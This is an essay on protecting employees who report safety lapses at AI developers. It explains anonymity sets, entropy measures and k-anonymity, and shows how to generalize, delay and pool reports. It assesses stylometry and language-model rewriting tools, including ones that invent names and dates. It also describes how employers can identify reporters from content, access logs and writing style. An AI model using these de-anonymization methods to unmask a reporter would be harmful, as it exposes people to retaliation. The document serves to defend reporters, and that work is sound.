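# Generalizing, delaying and pooling AI safety reports to protect the people who make them

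## How a report's content identifies its author

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into a computer network, and consider the results when deciding whether to release a model. The employees who run the tests and prepare the release are often the first to notice that a result is missing or that a manager has ignored it. An employee who raises such a concern with someone able to act on it makes a safety report. The employee is the reporter, the company whose conduct or systems the report concerns is the developer, and whoever receives the report, such as an auditor, a regulator or an independent reporting body, is the recipient.

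Reporters risk dismissal, demotion or quieter forms of punishment. A law can forbid such retaliation, and an anonymous channel can keep the employer from knowing whom to punish. Berendt and Schiffner explain in *Whistleblower protection in the digital age* (2022) that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies to provide an anonymous channel, while the European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive leaves that choice to its member states. AI developers also run such channels. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI offers staff an "Integrity Line" and promises that it has no way to identify a sender from a message's metadata, the technical traces that the message leaves behind.

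That promise covers the channel, but the text of the report can still identify the reporter. Three practices reduce this risk, though each also makes the report harder to investigate. Generalizing replaces a precise fact with a broader true one that more people could have known. Delaying holds a report back, often until the recipient can release several at once. Pooling collects reports from several teams or developers and passes them on without the source of each.

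### Why removing the name is not enough

In *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024) imagine a paint company where an employee, Jane Doe, sees her manager, John Smith, pour a toxic resin into a sink. In the most explicit of several versions of her report, she gives Smith's name, the date, the room and the chemical, but nothing about herself. Anyone with the company's organization chart can still see that Smith leads a group of about five employees, and if people there normally work only within their group, one of those five wrote the report.

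Another version contains no personal names. Doe writes that the head of the Colours and Lacquer Group poured a toxin away "after our group meeting" on a certain Tuesday in January. The word "our" places her in the group of five, and if the key-card log shows that only she stayed behind after the meeting, it singles her out. The version without names can therefore expose her more than the version with them. A last version says only that somebody poured a liquid into something on some date. Any employee of the company could have written it, but it is too vague to investigate. Doe might give herself away even there, and Staufer and colleagues included a misspelled word in it to show that a habitual error can identify the writer.

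Berendt and Schiffner group the ways a reporter can be identified by how much technology can help prevent them. They consider names, employee numbers and network addresses solvable problems for whoever designs the reporting system. Access logs, cameras and hidden marks in printed documents are harder, because the employer needs them for security and the reporting system can't control them. Content is perhaps the largest problem. If a report describes something said in one meeting, the people it accuses often know who was in the room. If only certain staff can see or understand a process, one of them must be behind a report about it. Berendt and Schiffner call this "epistemic non-anonymisability", and they doubt that any software can remove it once those circumstances exist. They also insist that it depends on employers' choices, such as holding tiny meetings and logging every file access,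 which leave few people who could have written any given report.

### The anonymity set

Computer scientists who design anonymous communication networks worked out how to measure anonymity. In 1988 David Chaum described the dining cryptographers' network, a protocol that lets a member of a group send a message so that an eavesdropper learns that someone in the group sent it but not who. Chaum measured its protection by the anonymity set, which is all the participants who could have sent the message, as seen by an observer who watches the whole network and has corrupted some of its members. Serjantov and Danezis note in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (2002) that a set of one gives no anonymity and that the best possible set is the whole network.

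*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) gives what is now the standard definition of anonymity. A person is anonymous when an attacker cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people, called the anonymity set. "Attacker" carries no moral judgment here, and the attacker's actions may be legal. The set depends on what the attacker knows, so the same message can have a large set for one reader and a small one for another. Pfitzmann and Hansen also assume that attackers don't forget, so each new fact can rule people out, and the set for a given message normally stays the same or gets smaller.

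They also assume that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message, which suits networks but fails for safety reports. Encryption can make this roughly true for someone tapping a line. It can't be true for the recipient, who has to read the report, or for the employer once the recipient puts the allegation to it.

### The employer and the outsider

The reader who poses a danger to someone reporting a safety lapse at an AI company nearly always works inside the company. The employer has calendars, document permissions, chat archives and door records, and its managers remember who argued with them, whereas a stranger who reads the published report has at best a partial list of staff. Security engineers make a similar distinction between external attackers, who can only eavesdrop on a system's communications or tamper with them, and internal attackers, who control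 part of the system.

Some employers may already have automated the search for whoever disclosed information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about the company's internal affairs into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email. The system then finds the files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The account comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. It concerns leaks to the press, but the same procedure could be applied to a safety report, and the resulting list would be an anonymity set for the report's author.

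Colleagues can often identify a report's author from its content without software. In qualitative research, Carolyn Ellis published a study of two Chesapeake fishing communities in 1986 without directly identifying anyone, but some of the people in it recognized themselves and one another. An account that hides identities from outsiders can still reveal them to the people who were there, a problem Tolich (2004) named in *Internal Confidentiality*.

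OpenAI's compliance team reviews AI safety concerns with "relevant subject matter experts", which is sensible because few others could judge them. But on a narrow technical question, those experts may well work near the reporter, and some may be in the anonymity set themselves. A member of the set who didn't write the report can rule herself out, though the employer can't, so a set of three leaves her with only two candidates.

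In the part of its policy that applies in the European Union, OpenAI seems to accept that a report's content can identify its author. It promises not to share information from which a reporter's identity "may be directly or indirectly deduced" beyond authorized staff, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it.

### A failed test and 3,000 employees

Suppose an AI developer has 3,000 staff. Before it releases a new model, a team runs a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether the model can do a specific harmful thing, in this case break into a protected computer network. The model fails because it scores above the company's limit for release. The release manager leaves the result out of the file the executives use to make their decision, and they approve the release.

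Each detail a reporter includes rules out some of the staff as the possible source. According to the company's records, 240 people had permission to read test results. Of these, 60 worked on the release and could know what went into the file, and 12 of the 60 ran the test. Three of those 12 were in the meeting where the release manager dropped the result, and one of the three decides to report it.

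| What the reporter writes | People who could have written it | Bits the employer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The company cuts corners on safety before releases | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| A model failed a dangerous-capability test | 240 | 7.9 |
| The release file left out the failed result | 60 | 5.9 |
| How the test run went, hour by hour | 12 | 3.6 |
| What the release manager told the meeting | 3 | 1.6 |

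The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the set size. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates in half, so an employer needs about six such answers to identify the reporter in a set of 60, and one or two in a set of three. Any remark about the reporter's own part, such as "I told him this was a mistake", supplies the last of these answers.

The allegation is that the failed result was missing from the file, and this alone narrows the set of possible reporters to 60. No rewording can raise that number without dropping the accusation. The course of the test run and the words spoken in the meeting are identifying details that narrow the set further without naming anyone. An investigator would want these details first, because she could use them to decide which log to request and which people to interview. OpenAI warns in its policy that it may be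 unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. A reporter with this story can therefore choose a set of between 3 and 60 people, but each step toward 60 removes some evidence.

An outsider can infer much less. If she knows only that the developer employs 3,000 people, and not who attends which meeting, she learns from the most detailed version only that the author was an insider on the release. She couldn't narrow that down to sixty names, let alone three.

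The counts also depend on which records the employer uses. The 240 are people with permission to open the results, but if the access log shows that only 25 did, the employer will start with those 25. The report's author may also be outside all the smaller sets. One of the twelve may have told a friend in another department who has no access to test results. If the friend wrote the report, they would belong to no set in the table except the whole staff, and the employer's search of the smaller sets would put innocent colleagues in danger.

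### k-anonymity

A reporter or recipient who wants a rule can borrow k-anonymity, which Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002 for publishing tables, such as medical or census data, with the names removed. Some of the remaining columns, such as age, sex and postal code, are quasi-identifiers. None of them singles a person out, but a reader can match them in combination against another list, such as a voter register. A table is k-anonymous if at least k records share each combination of quasi-identifier values in it. Nobody can then narrow a record down to fewer than k people by matching those columns. If a combination is too rare, the publisher coarsens the values, for example from a birth date to a birth year, until at least k records share it.

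In the example, a recipient with a threshold of k = 10 would pass on the account of the test run, which fits twelve people, and hold back the account of the meeting, which fits three. The analogy is loose because the publisher of a table decides in advance which columns an outsider could match, whereas a report has no columns. Staufer and colleagues, drawing on earlier privacy research, note that any attribute can identify someone in combination with others. The recipient also can't see the developer's door records, so she may pass on an account that she believes fits twelve people when it fits one.

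The rule has a second gap. It counts candidates and ignores how likely each of them is.

### Effective set size

Suppose one of the twelve testers had objected, in front of the release manager, to leaving the result out. When the report arrives, the managers suspect her first. Suppose they give her half of the suspicion and divide the other half evenly among her eleven colleagues. The anonymity set still has twelve members, since any of them could have written the report, but she is under six times as much suspicion as she would be if the managers suspected all twelve equally.

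Serjantov and Danezis raised this objection to counting using the example of a pool mix, a server that collects messages, forwards most of them in random order and keeps a few back for the next round. Every message that ever entered the mix has some tiny probability of still being inside, so the anonymity set of each outgoing message contains every past sender and grows forever. The set becomes huge, but the user learns almost nothing from its size.

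They proposed to measure the attacker's uncertainty instead, with the entropy that Claude Shannon had defined for information theory. Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, arrived at the same idea independently. If the attacker gives candidate number i the probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

summed over all candidates. It is the average number of bits that the attacker still lacks. When all N candidates are equally likely, H equals log₂ N, its highest possible value, which is how the last column of the table came about. When one candidate has probability 1, H is zero.

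In the sum for the twelve testers, the objector has probability 1/2 and contributes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits. The other eleven have probability 1/22 each and together contribute 1/2 × log₂ 22 = 2.23 bits. The total is 2.73 bits, compared with 3.58 if suspicion were even. Serjantov and Danezis call this entropy the effective size of the set. Raising 2 to the power of 2.73 converts it to a number of people, about 6.6. The uneven suspicion reduces the group's anonymity about as much as if the employer had cleared five of the twelve.

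An effective size of 6.6 still greatly overstates the objector's own protection, because the employer's best single guess is her name, and on these numbers that guess is right half the time. Entropy describes uncertainty across the whole group, and Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that it can rise without limit while the "likely suspects" gain nothing. Suppose the reporter generalizes the text until it fits all 240 people with access, but the employer still gives the objector half of the suspicion. The entropy rises to 4.95 bits and the effective size to about 31, but the employer's best guess is still right half the time.

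Whether she still bears half of the suspicion depends on how plausible the employer finds the people added by the broader wording. Half of the suspicion in a group of twelve means that the employer thinks she is eleven times as likely to report as any one colleague. If the other 228 people with access are about as plausible as the testers, that same ratio gives her 11 parts in 250, a little over 4 percent, and generalizing has worked very well. If most of them never opened the results and have no interest in the matter, the employer will discount them and go back to suspecting her.

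Díaz and colleagues also divide the entropy by its maximum, which gives a degree of anonymity between 0 and 1. The twelve testers score 0.76, slightly below the minimum of 0.8 that Díaz and colleagues tentatively suggest. The scale can mislead reporters, because two equally likely suspects score a perfect 1, and with two suspects a score of 0.8 means that the attacker is about 75 percent sure of one of them. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that the right minimum depends on the use and needs testing. They also discuss an older measure by Reiter and Rubin, one minus the probability of the person in question, which they find useful for the worst case but which doesn't show how far that person stands out from the rest. The worst case matters most to a reporter, because an employer doesn't need proof to move her off a project or pass her over for promotion, and a fair suspicion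 may be enough. It makes sense to quote both the effective size for the group and the best guess for the person most at risk.

A report can also identify its author by repeating an objection she is already known to have raised, which is a common situation. OpenAI tells its staff that AI safety concerns are often best raised in normal discussion, and its policy reserves escalation for concerns "not being addressed through discussion and collaboration". This is sound advice for getting problems fixed, but an employee who follows it has put her name to the concern before she uses the anonymous line, and the managers who dismissed it will remember who raised it.

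### Several reports by one person

These figures are for a single report, but people who notice one problem often notice another. For each report, an employer can list the people who could have written it. If it concludes that one person wrote them all, only the people on every list remain candidates.

A reporter can quickly lose her anonymity as she writes more reports. Suppose she writes three in a year about unrelated matters, each of which 240 of the 3,000 staff could have known about, and the three groups overlap only by chance. After the first report, 239 colleagues could also be the author. Each has about an 8 percent chance of belonging to the second group, which leaves about 19. After the third report, one or two remain. Real groups overlap more than this because people who work together know the same things, so the number will usually fall more slowly. But someone whose work crosses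 departments, such as a security engineer, may be the only person who could have known about all three matters.

The risk from a second report depends on whether the employer can link it to the first. Pfitzmann and Hansen call two messages unlinkable when the attacker's estimated probability that they have the same sender stays close to one divided by the number of possible senders. For two reports with the same 240 candidates, that would be about 0.4 percent. But few employees ever write an anonymous safety report, so a company that gets two in a year will suspect a single author before comparing the wording. Similar phrasing or a remark like "as I reported in March" strengthens the suspicion, which is one reason to rewrite a report before passing it on.

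Follow-up questions have the same effect on a smaller scale. Anonymous channels commonly give the reporter a case number or password so that the recipient can write back. Berendt and Schiffner point out that such credentials are a pseudonym, because they link the messages of one case even when they don't lead to a name. OpenAI's Integrity Line lets the company ask an anonymous reporter for more information, and the reporter may decline. Each answer is one more message by the same author. In the example, a seemingly harmless reply such as "I wasn't there for the second half of the meeting" may give the employer the last bit it needs to identify the reporter.

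New hires don't add to the possible authors of an earlier report. An employee who starts in June can't have written a report that the employer received in March, and if the employer concludes that the same person wrote a later report, it can rule out the new employee for that one too.

Generalizing, delaying and pooling affect the set of possible authors in different ways. Generalizing removes identifying details, so people whom those details had excluded become candidates again. If the report omits the meeting and the course of the test run, the number of candidates rises from 3 to 60. The campaign page *You Are Not Alone* gives tech workers the same advice, to consider sharing only the portion that more people know. Generalizing doesn't remove suspicion based on something outside the text, such as an earlier objection. Delaying doesn't add anyone to the 60 by itself, but it removes the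 clue in the timing, which would otherwise point to whoever was at work, or visibly angry, when the report was submitted. It can also widen the set if more people learn of the omission in the meantime and the employer can't tell when the reporter wrote. Pooling adds candidates from other developers. If five developers of this size had each left a failed test out of a release decision, a report that fitted all five would have 300 possible authors instead of 60, as long as no developer could recognize its own test in it.

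## Rewriting a report in more general terms

Generalizing is easiest with a complete draft in hand. The reporter writes down everything she knows and then works through the text in order. She lists every identifying detail, estimates how many people knew each one, decides which facts the recipient needs in order to act, generalizes or drops the rest, and reads what remains as a whole. In the running example, one of the three testers at the meeting might start with this:

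> On Tuesday 10 March the release manager told three of us that the result of the network break-in test would not go into the file for the executives. I told him this was a mistake. We had run the test the day before. It crashed in the afternoon and we restarted it. The model completed 24 of the 40 tasks, and the limit for release is 10. On Friday the executives approved the release.

### From a list of details to a shorter report

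The dates and the name of the test are easy to spot. She is more likely to miss the crash, which seems like a harmless technical detail, and the words "us" and "I". Next to each detail, she notes how many people knew it and whether the recipient needs it.

| Detail in the draft | People who knew it | Does the recipient need it? | What the reporter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her objection | 3, but it points to her alone | No | Drops it |
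| What the manager told the meeting | 3 | Only to show intent | Drops it |
| The crash and the restart | 12 | Only to recognize the right test run | Drops it |
| The result missing from the file | 60 | Yes, it is the allegation | Keeps it |
| 24 tasks, with a limit of 10 | 240 with access, fewer who looked | Only that it was over the limit | Writes "above the limit" |
| The release itself | Everyone | Yes | Keeps it |

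She should count only the people the employer would consider possible sources, which for the test result may mean just the 25 people in the access log. Staufer and colleagues point out that a writer often can't be sure how large the set is, because she doesn't know everything the employer could cross-reference. They also warn against trusting a threshold, since a company that can't tell which of five people wrote a report could dismiss the whole department.

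Whether the recipient needs a fact depends on what makes the conduct wrong. In Staufer and colleagues' paint company story, the shape of the sink probably makes no difference to whether pouring something into it was illegal, but the identity of the chemical may. Here the executives did wrong by approving a release without seeing a result above the company's own limit. The recipient needs to know which release it was, that such a result existed and that the file lacked it. She can often judge which facts matter better than the reporter can, but the reporter knows far more about who was in the room.

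Most details can be replaced with any of several broader wordings. In *Generation of Replacement Options in Text Sanitization*, Olstad, Papadopoulou and Lison (2023) built a program that proposes increasingly general replacements, so that "drummer" becomes "percussionist", then "instrumentalist", "musician", "artist" and finally "person". They told their annotators to choose the most informative and readable replacement that does not disclose the person's identity. A broader phrase isn't always safer. They point out in their instructions that "capital of Norway" is no improvement on "Oslo", because only one city fits it. Similarly, "a cybersecurity test" doesn't hide which test is meant if the developer runs only one.

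A report could describe the break-in test in increasingly general terms, as a "network break-in test", a "cybersecurity test", a "dangerous-capability test" or a "safety test". The last term is too general, because a reader could think it means a check for rude language. A safety report therefore needs a minimum level of information as well as a maximum level of risk. If no wording meets both limits, the reporter has to accept more risk, find another way to pass on the detail, or not send the report.

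People who do this work don't always agree on the right replacement. Nine annotators chose replacements in 553 Wikipedia biographies, and where several worked on the same text, their agreement averaged 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Olstad and colleagues' summary, the annotators found a usable general term for 64 percent of the phrases and left a blank for the rest. They left a blank for about 41 percent of the phrases that were not names, places, dates or another standard type, and most technical facts in a safety report would fall into this group.

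A generalized report still has to be true. A reporter can replace "on Tuesday 10 March" with "in March", but changing it to "on Thursday" to mislead the employer is inventing evidence. Once the employer shows that nothing happened on that Thursday, the recipient has little reason to believe the rest of the report.

### Reading the remaining details together

The details left in a report have to be safe in combination, like the columns of a published table. Suppose the reporter wants to add that the security team had complained about an earlier release. Forty people know about that complaint and sixty know about the missing result, so each fact seems reasonably safe on its own. But if only four people know both, a report with both facts has four possible authors.

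The number she needs is therefore the number of people who knew everything that is left in the text. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) introduced a method called BRANCH for estimating it from free text, such as a Reddit post. As *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) explains, a language model puts the disclosed facts in order, decides which of them depend on which, and estimates each fact's probability given the earlier ones it depends on. Multiplying these probabilities by the population gives the expected number of people who match them all. For the example, with each share taken from the group before it, the sum is

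3,000 × 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 3

where 8 percent of the staff have access to results, a quarter of those worked on the release, a fifth of those ran the test and a quarter of those were at the meeting. The dependence matters a great deal. Testers are 0.4 percent of the staff and release workers 2 percent, and someone who multiplied these shares and the 8 percent as if they were unrelated would expect 0.02 people to fit all three descriptions, when the answer is 12. BRANCH takes its figures from what the model has learned about population statistics, which is fine for a nurse in Austin. No survey covers who attended a meeting at an AI company, so the reporter would have to supply those numbers herself.

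Some experimental evidence favours reading a report's details in combination. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) tested using a language model to reword selected phrases so that nobody could find the original document by searching. Selecting phrases one at a time apparently left a good share of the documents traceable, while also selecting combinations of up to three phrases left almost none traceable.

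### The same report at four levels

If the reporter drops only her own objection and the exact figures, her report still fits the three people who were at the meeting:

> At a meeting on 10 March, the release manager said that the result of the network break-in test would stay out of the file for the executives. The model had scored above the limit for release.

With these details, the recipient can ask for the meeting invitation and minutes, question the people who were present, and confront the manager about his decision. If the account holds up, she can conclude that he left the result out on purpose. But once she asks about the meeting, the manager knows that one of three people talked, and he remembers which of them objected.

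Without the meeting, but with the course of the test, the report fits the twelve testers:

> The test of whether the model can break into a protected network crashed partway through, and the team restarted it. The model then scored above the limit for release. The file the executives used to approve the release does not contain this result.

The recipient can ask for the log of the test and recognize the right run. This helps if the company repeated the test and offers her a later run in which the model passed. She can conclude that the result existed and is missing, but she can't tell from the text whether somebody removed it or forgot it.

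Without the course of the test, the report fits the sixty people who worked on the release:

> Before its latest release, the company tested the model for dangerous abilities. One result was above the company's own limit. The file the executives used to approve the release did not include that result.

An investigator can still check this without a witness by asking for the full list of test results for that model and comparing it with the file. But she may not notice if the company gives her an incomplete list, because she doesn't know which test to look for. She also can't say who left the result out or why.

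The last version fits all 240 people with access to test results:

> A model that the company has released had failed one of its tests for dangerous abilities.

The recipient could ask for the results of every released model and would probably find the failure. The company could then reply that its executives sometimes accept a risk after weighing it. Because the more general report omits the accusation, nothing in it would lead her to ask whether the executives had seen the result, and she would have to uncover the accusation herself.

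In this example, the wording that fits sixty people seems the best of the four. Going from twelve people to sixty makes the group five times larger, but the recipient loses a way to recognize one test run. Going from sixty to 240 makes it only four times larger, and she loses the allegation. The best wording will differ for other stories, since the allegation alone may fit far fewer than sixty people.

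### A precise version and a general version

The reporter can also write two versions of the report. She gives the recipient the precise one, which any of three people could have written, to help the recipient judge whether the account is credible and where to look. The developer, other officials and the public see only the general one, which any of sixty people could have written.

AURA, a program that Li, Wen and Li (2026) describe in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, produces something close to a two-version report, although it was designed for interview transcripts. It replaces each risky passage with a numbered placeholder and keeps a list of the original words. It then fills the gaps with several sets of broader wordings, discards those that are still too specific, and chooses the one that reveals the least about the person. It considers the loss of useful content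 only to break ties. In a two-version report, the list of original words would stay with the recipient. Li and colleagues suggest that an organization could also use AURA only to mark the passages and have a person write the replacements. That would suit a safety report better, because a wrong word can change the accusation. In a test on 53 interviews, AURA kept about three quarters of the information that Li and colleagues checked for, and search agents still identified between zero and seven of the interviewees.

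Under this arrangement, the reporter's safety depends on the recipient rather than on the text. It does little to protect the reporter if the recipient is part of the developer, such as a compliance team, because the developer then already has the precise version. With an outside recipient, the protection depends on how few people there can open the precise version, whether a court or the developer's lawyers can force them to hand it over, and how long they keep it. If the precise version is stolen, it does more damage than the general one would.

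The protection also depends on what the recipient does with her knowledge. If she asks the developer for "the log of the run that crashed on 9 March", she reveals that she knows what the twelve testers knew, however general the circulating version is. She could instead ask for the logs of every dangerous-capability test from that quarter and look for the crash herself.

A third condition is that only one general version circulates. Suppose the recipient tells a regulator about a result missing from a release file, and tells a journalist that a tester described a crashed run at the same company. Each account alone may be harmless, but someone who reads both can again narrow the source to twelve people. Once the reporter has agreed to a wording, it is safest for everyone to repeat it word for word.

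### Removing the writer's style

Even a carefully generalized report can reveal its author through her writing style. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing habits such as sentence length, punctuation and the choice of small words. An employer can use it to compare the report with its employees' emails and chat messages, and if the content has already narrowed the candidates to sixty people, the employer only needs to tell those sixty apart.

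In 2024, Staufer and colleagues built a tool that addresses wording and content together. It assigns each relevant word one of three levels of concern. Names of people, places and organizations start at the highest level, as do dates and pronouns. Misspellings, unusual words and other proper names, such as book titles, start in the middle. Ordinary nouns, adjectives and adverbs start at the lowest level, "potentially concerning", and the tool leaves them unchanged unless the reporter raises their level.

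At the highest level, the tool removes a word or replaces it with a vague one, so that a person's name becomes "certain person" and a pronoun becomes "somebody". In the middle of the scale, it uses a more general word, such as "vehicle" for "car", and bars its language model from reusing a marked adjective or any synonym. The model then paraphrases the whole text, which repairs the grammar and makes the style less distinctive.

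The reporter sees the levels as grey, yellow and red and can change each of them before the rewriting starts. Staufer and colleagues leave the final choice of levels to her because a program can't make it for her. Other tools search the web to estimate how much a phrase could help identify someone, but whistleblowers are rarely well known and what they disclose is often new, so a search would usually find nothing.

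Staufer and colleagues tested the tool's effect on style with film reviews by 62 authors from the IMDb website. Software trained to recognize the authors identified the right one for 98.81 percent of the original reviews and 31.22 percent of the rewritten ones, compared with 1.6 percent for blind guessing. They also state that the tool preserves up to 73.1 percent of the meaning, but that figure comes from a different setting, with a smaller model and a gentler paraphrase, and no single version of the tool achieved both results. The 73.1 percent is a similarity score between numerical representations of the two texts. Staufer and colleagues caution that such scores are useful for comparing settings but have no direct interpretation on their own.

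Their tool treated every writer the same way, but more recent work first identifies what gives a particular writer away. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that tries to name the author of a news article. Their method, SALA, measures features such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation, and a language model uses the measurements to compare the article with earlier work by each candidate. The agent then lists the features that led it to the author, and this list becomes the instructions for rewriting the article. For example, if technical vocabulary gave the writer away, the instructions would be to vary it.

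In one test the agent had to decide whether an article came from a particular journalist, when half of the articles were by other people. It scored 0.827 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. An ordinary paraphrase lowered the score only to 0.762, while guided rewriting lowered it to 0.561, which Zhang and Zhang consider close to guessing. In a harder test without a named suspect, the agent's top three guesses included the true author for 15.6 percent of the original articles, 3.5 percent after paraphrasing and 1.2 percent after guided rewriting. The comparison somewhat favours the defence, because the same agent advised on the rewriting and then tried to recognize the rewritten articles. An employer with a different method might notice habits that SALA ignores. Zhang and Zhang checked that the meaning stayed largely the same but give no figure.

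Plain paraphrasing may be weaker still against a strong model that already knows the writer. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 could name who wrote 16.8 percent of Reddit posts before paraphrasing and 10.4 percent after. Among 34 stories by writers the model knew very well, it named the writer of 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 after. Few employees are famous enough for a public model to know their prose, but an employer could give a model their messages.

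### Several rewritten reports

A reporter who writes more than once has a further problem, because small habits that survive in each text add up. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, address it by choosing the rewritten texts as a group. Their system first reduces each text to an abstract, so that the model which writes the new version never works from the original sentences. It produces several new versions of each text, discards the half that is stylistically closest to the original, and gives each remaining candidate a score:

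score = 0.6 × similarity to the author's other texts − 0.4 × similarity to texts by other people

The lowest score wins. The system thus prefers a version that makes one person's texts look less alike and more like everybody else's.

Ma and colleagues tried this on posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users. With one post per comparison, an attribution program put the true author among its top eight guesses 45.6 percent of the time for the original posts and about 3 percent of the time for the synthetic versions. With sixteen posts, it did so every time for the originals and about 61 percent of the time for the synthetic versions. The protection is considerable for one report and much weaker for a long series, but few reporters will write sixteen.

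Making a text resemble other people's writing can put those people at risk, which matters more in a company than on Reddit. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a program could wrongly attribute the synthetic texts to a similar writer, and they recommend extra safeguards when the surrounding group is small. In a set of twelve testers, the similar writer is a colleague, who might then face the retaliation meant for the reporter.

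An employee of an AI company should also consider where the rewriting takes place, because pasting the precise draft into her employer's own chatbot gives it to the employer. Staufer and colleagues' tool works without an internet connection, although slightly less well. Li and colleagues found that freely downloadable models, which a reporter could run on her own computer, did at least as well as a commercial one.

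### Why film reviews are a weak stand-in

Film reviews are convenient for experiments because many people have each written hundreds of them under their own names. Almost anyone could have seen the film, so the subject rules out hardly any of the 62 writers, and a program has to rely mostly on how they write. The subject of a safety report rules out most of the possible writers. The missing test result excludes 2,940 of the 3,000 employees before anyone examines the writing style.

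In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) removed the names from signed scientific peer reviews, in which experts comment on technical work much as a tester comments on a test. A program then looked for each reviewer's own paper among a median of 414 candidates. The true paper was in the program's top ten for 63.4 percent of the reviews, compared with 5.3 percent expected by chance.

Wang and Luo then had an AI model heavily paraphrase the reviews into neutral academic English. The information the program could get from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the information from content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. The program still ranked the true paper in its top ten for 49.7 percent of the reviews. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) similarly reports that heavy AI rewriting destroyed more than three quarters of what one attribution program could recover from blogs and from emails at the energy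 company Enron, but had little effect on texts whose topic largely gave away the author.

So a fall from 98.81 to 31.22 percent on film reviews indicates how well a tool hides style, not how likely a reporter is to escape notice. Even if a tool removed every trace of her style from the version that describes the test run, the employer would still have twelve names. In one respect, film reviews probably exaggerate the danger, because the software learned each author's style from other film reviews. An employer would have to compare a formal report with chat messages, and style does not always carry over from one kind of writing to another.

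### Changed meaning, lost severity, invented detail

Rewriting a text to make it less like the original can also make it less accurate. Staufer and colleagues ran their tool on testimony by a whistleblower in the tax case against Hunter Biden. He had said that the tax division of the US Department of Justice, which he called "DOJ Tax", went from approving charges to declining them. In the rewritten text, a "proper noun" decided "to defer the approval", so the refusal became partly a postponement and readers could no longer tell who had made the decision. The tool also replaced "case" with "matter", "situation" and "issue" within one sentence, which hides a habit of wording but may leave readers unsure how many cases there were.

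Newer systems do better but still make mistakes. Li and colleagues asked people to compare originals with AURA's rewrites, and the raters judged 86.9 percent of 122 pairs faithful. An error rate of about one in eight may be tolerable in a collection of interviews but not in an accusation against a named company.

A report rewritten in more general terms can stay true but no longer show how serious the problem was. The model in the example completed 24 tasks with a limit of 10, but "above the limit" would also describe a model that completed 11. The reporter could write "more than twice the limit", but that would point toward people who had seen the score. None of the tests described here measured this kind of loss. Ma and colleagues came closest by checking whether rewritten posts kept the positive or negative tone of the originals, which between 83 and 85.5 percent of the Reddit posts did.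 But tone doesn't show severity, since a calm sentence can describe something grave, and a text can stay negative while reducing a dangerous failure to "a problem with a test".

Invented detail is probably the worst of these faults, because it can send an investigation in the wrong direction. Staufer and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and it invented an average of 5.24 names, dates and similar items per case. About 43 percent of the rewritten cases contained new article numbers, 20 percent contained new dates, and almost 5 percent named people who had nothing to do with the case. In a safety report, a made-up date could let the developer truthfully deny running a test that day, and a made-up name could get an innocent person accused.

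The tool also let some real names back in, because the model restored them with slightly different spellings. The reporter should therefore compare the finished text, line by line, with the list of details she made at the start. She should remove any fact that isn't on the list, because the model added it, and any detail she had decided to drop.

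## Testing whether the author can still be identified

The reporter can compare the finished text with her list to check whether a dropped detail is back in the text. But she is badly placed to judge whether the details she kept still identify her, because she already knows who wrote the report. Before the report circulates, the recipient can ask someone else to try to work out who wrote it.

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends a similar check for organizations that want to release data as anonymous. In this "motivated intruder" test, the organization considers what a determined person would be reasonably likely to find out. The law firm Boyes Turner explains that the imagined intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and questions people who know the individual. For a safety report, the intruder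 would be a manager with access to the developer's records. The recipient can't fully imitate this manager, because questioning the reporter's colleagues would reveal that somebody had made a report.

### A test of the example report

The recipient should set her limits before anyone reads the text, so she isn't tempted to adjust them to fit the result. For example, she might require at least ten possible authors, none of them more than 10 percent likely to have written the report. A former employee who left before the events makes a good reviewer, because he knows who does what at the company and is unlikely to have written the report. He sees only the general version. He lists the people or groups who could have written it, estimates how likely each is, and marks the words that led him to them. The recipient then rewrites those words and gives the new version to a different reviewer, since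 the first can't forget what he has read.

Suppose she starts with the version that fits sixty people, but adds the sentence "The team had to start the test again." The first reviewer replies that only the testers, about a dozen people, would know this, so she deletes it. The second reviewer narrows the report to the sixty people who worked on the release, but remembers that one of them has complained about release files before. He gives that person a 25 percent chance of being the reporter and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The effective set size is still about 37, far above ten, even though his best guess has a one in four chance of being right. Further rewording would hardly help, because the suspicion comes from the old complaint. The recipient should tell the reporter, who can then wait, accept the risk or withdraw the report.

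A language model can replace the reviewer if it runs on a computer that the recipient controls, so that no AI company sees the report. Li and colleagues built such a test into AURA. A model infers personal attributes from the text, rewrites it to hide them, and repeats this until it can infer nothing more or reaches a set number of rounds.

AURA uses a web-searching agent only at the start, to find out which details could identify the person, because using one in every round would have cost too much. When AURA looked only for eight fixed attributes, such as age and occupation, search agents could still identify between 3 and 14 of the 53 interviewees. When it also looked for the details the first search had found, they identified at most 7. For a safety report, the equivalent search would cover the developer's internal documents, which an outside recipient doesn't have. The reporter can partly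 make up for this by giving the recipient her list of how many people knew each detail.

### Outsiders and published interviews

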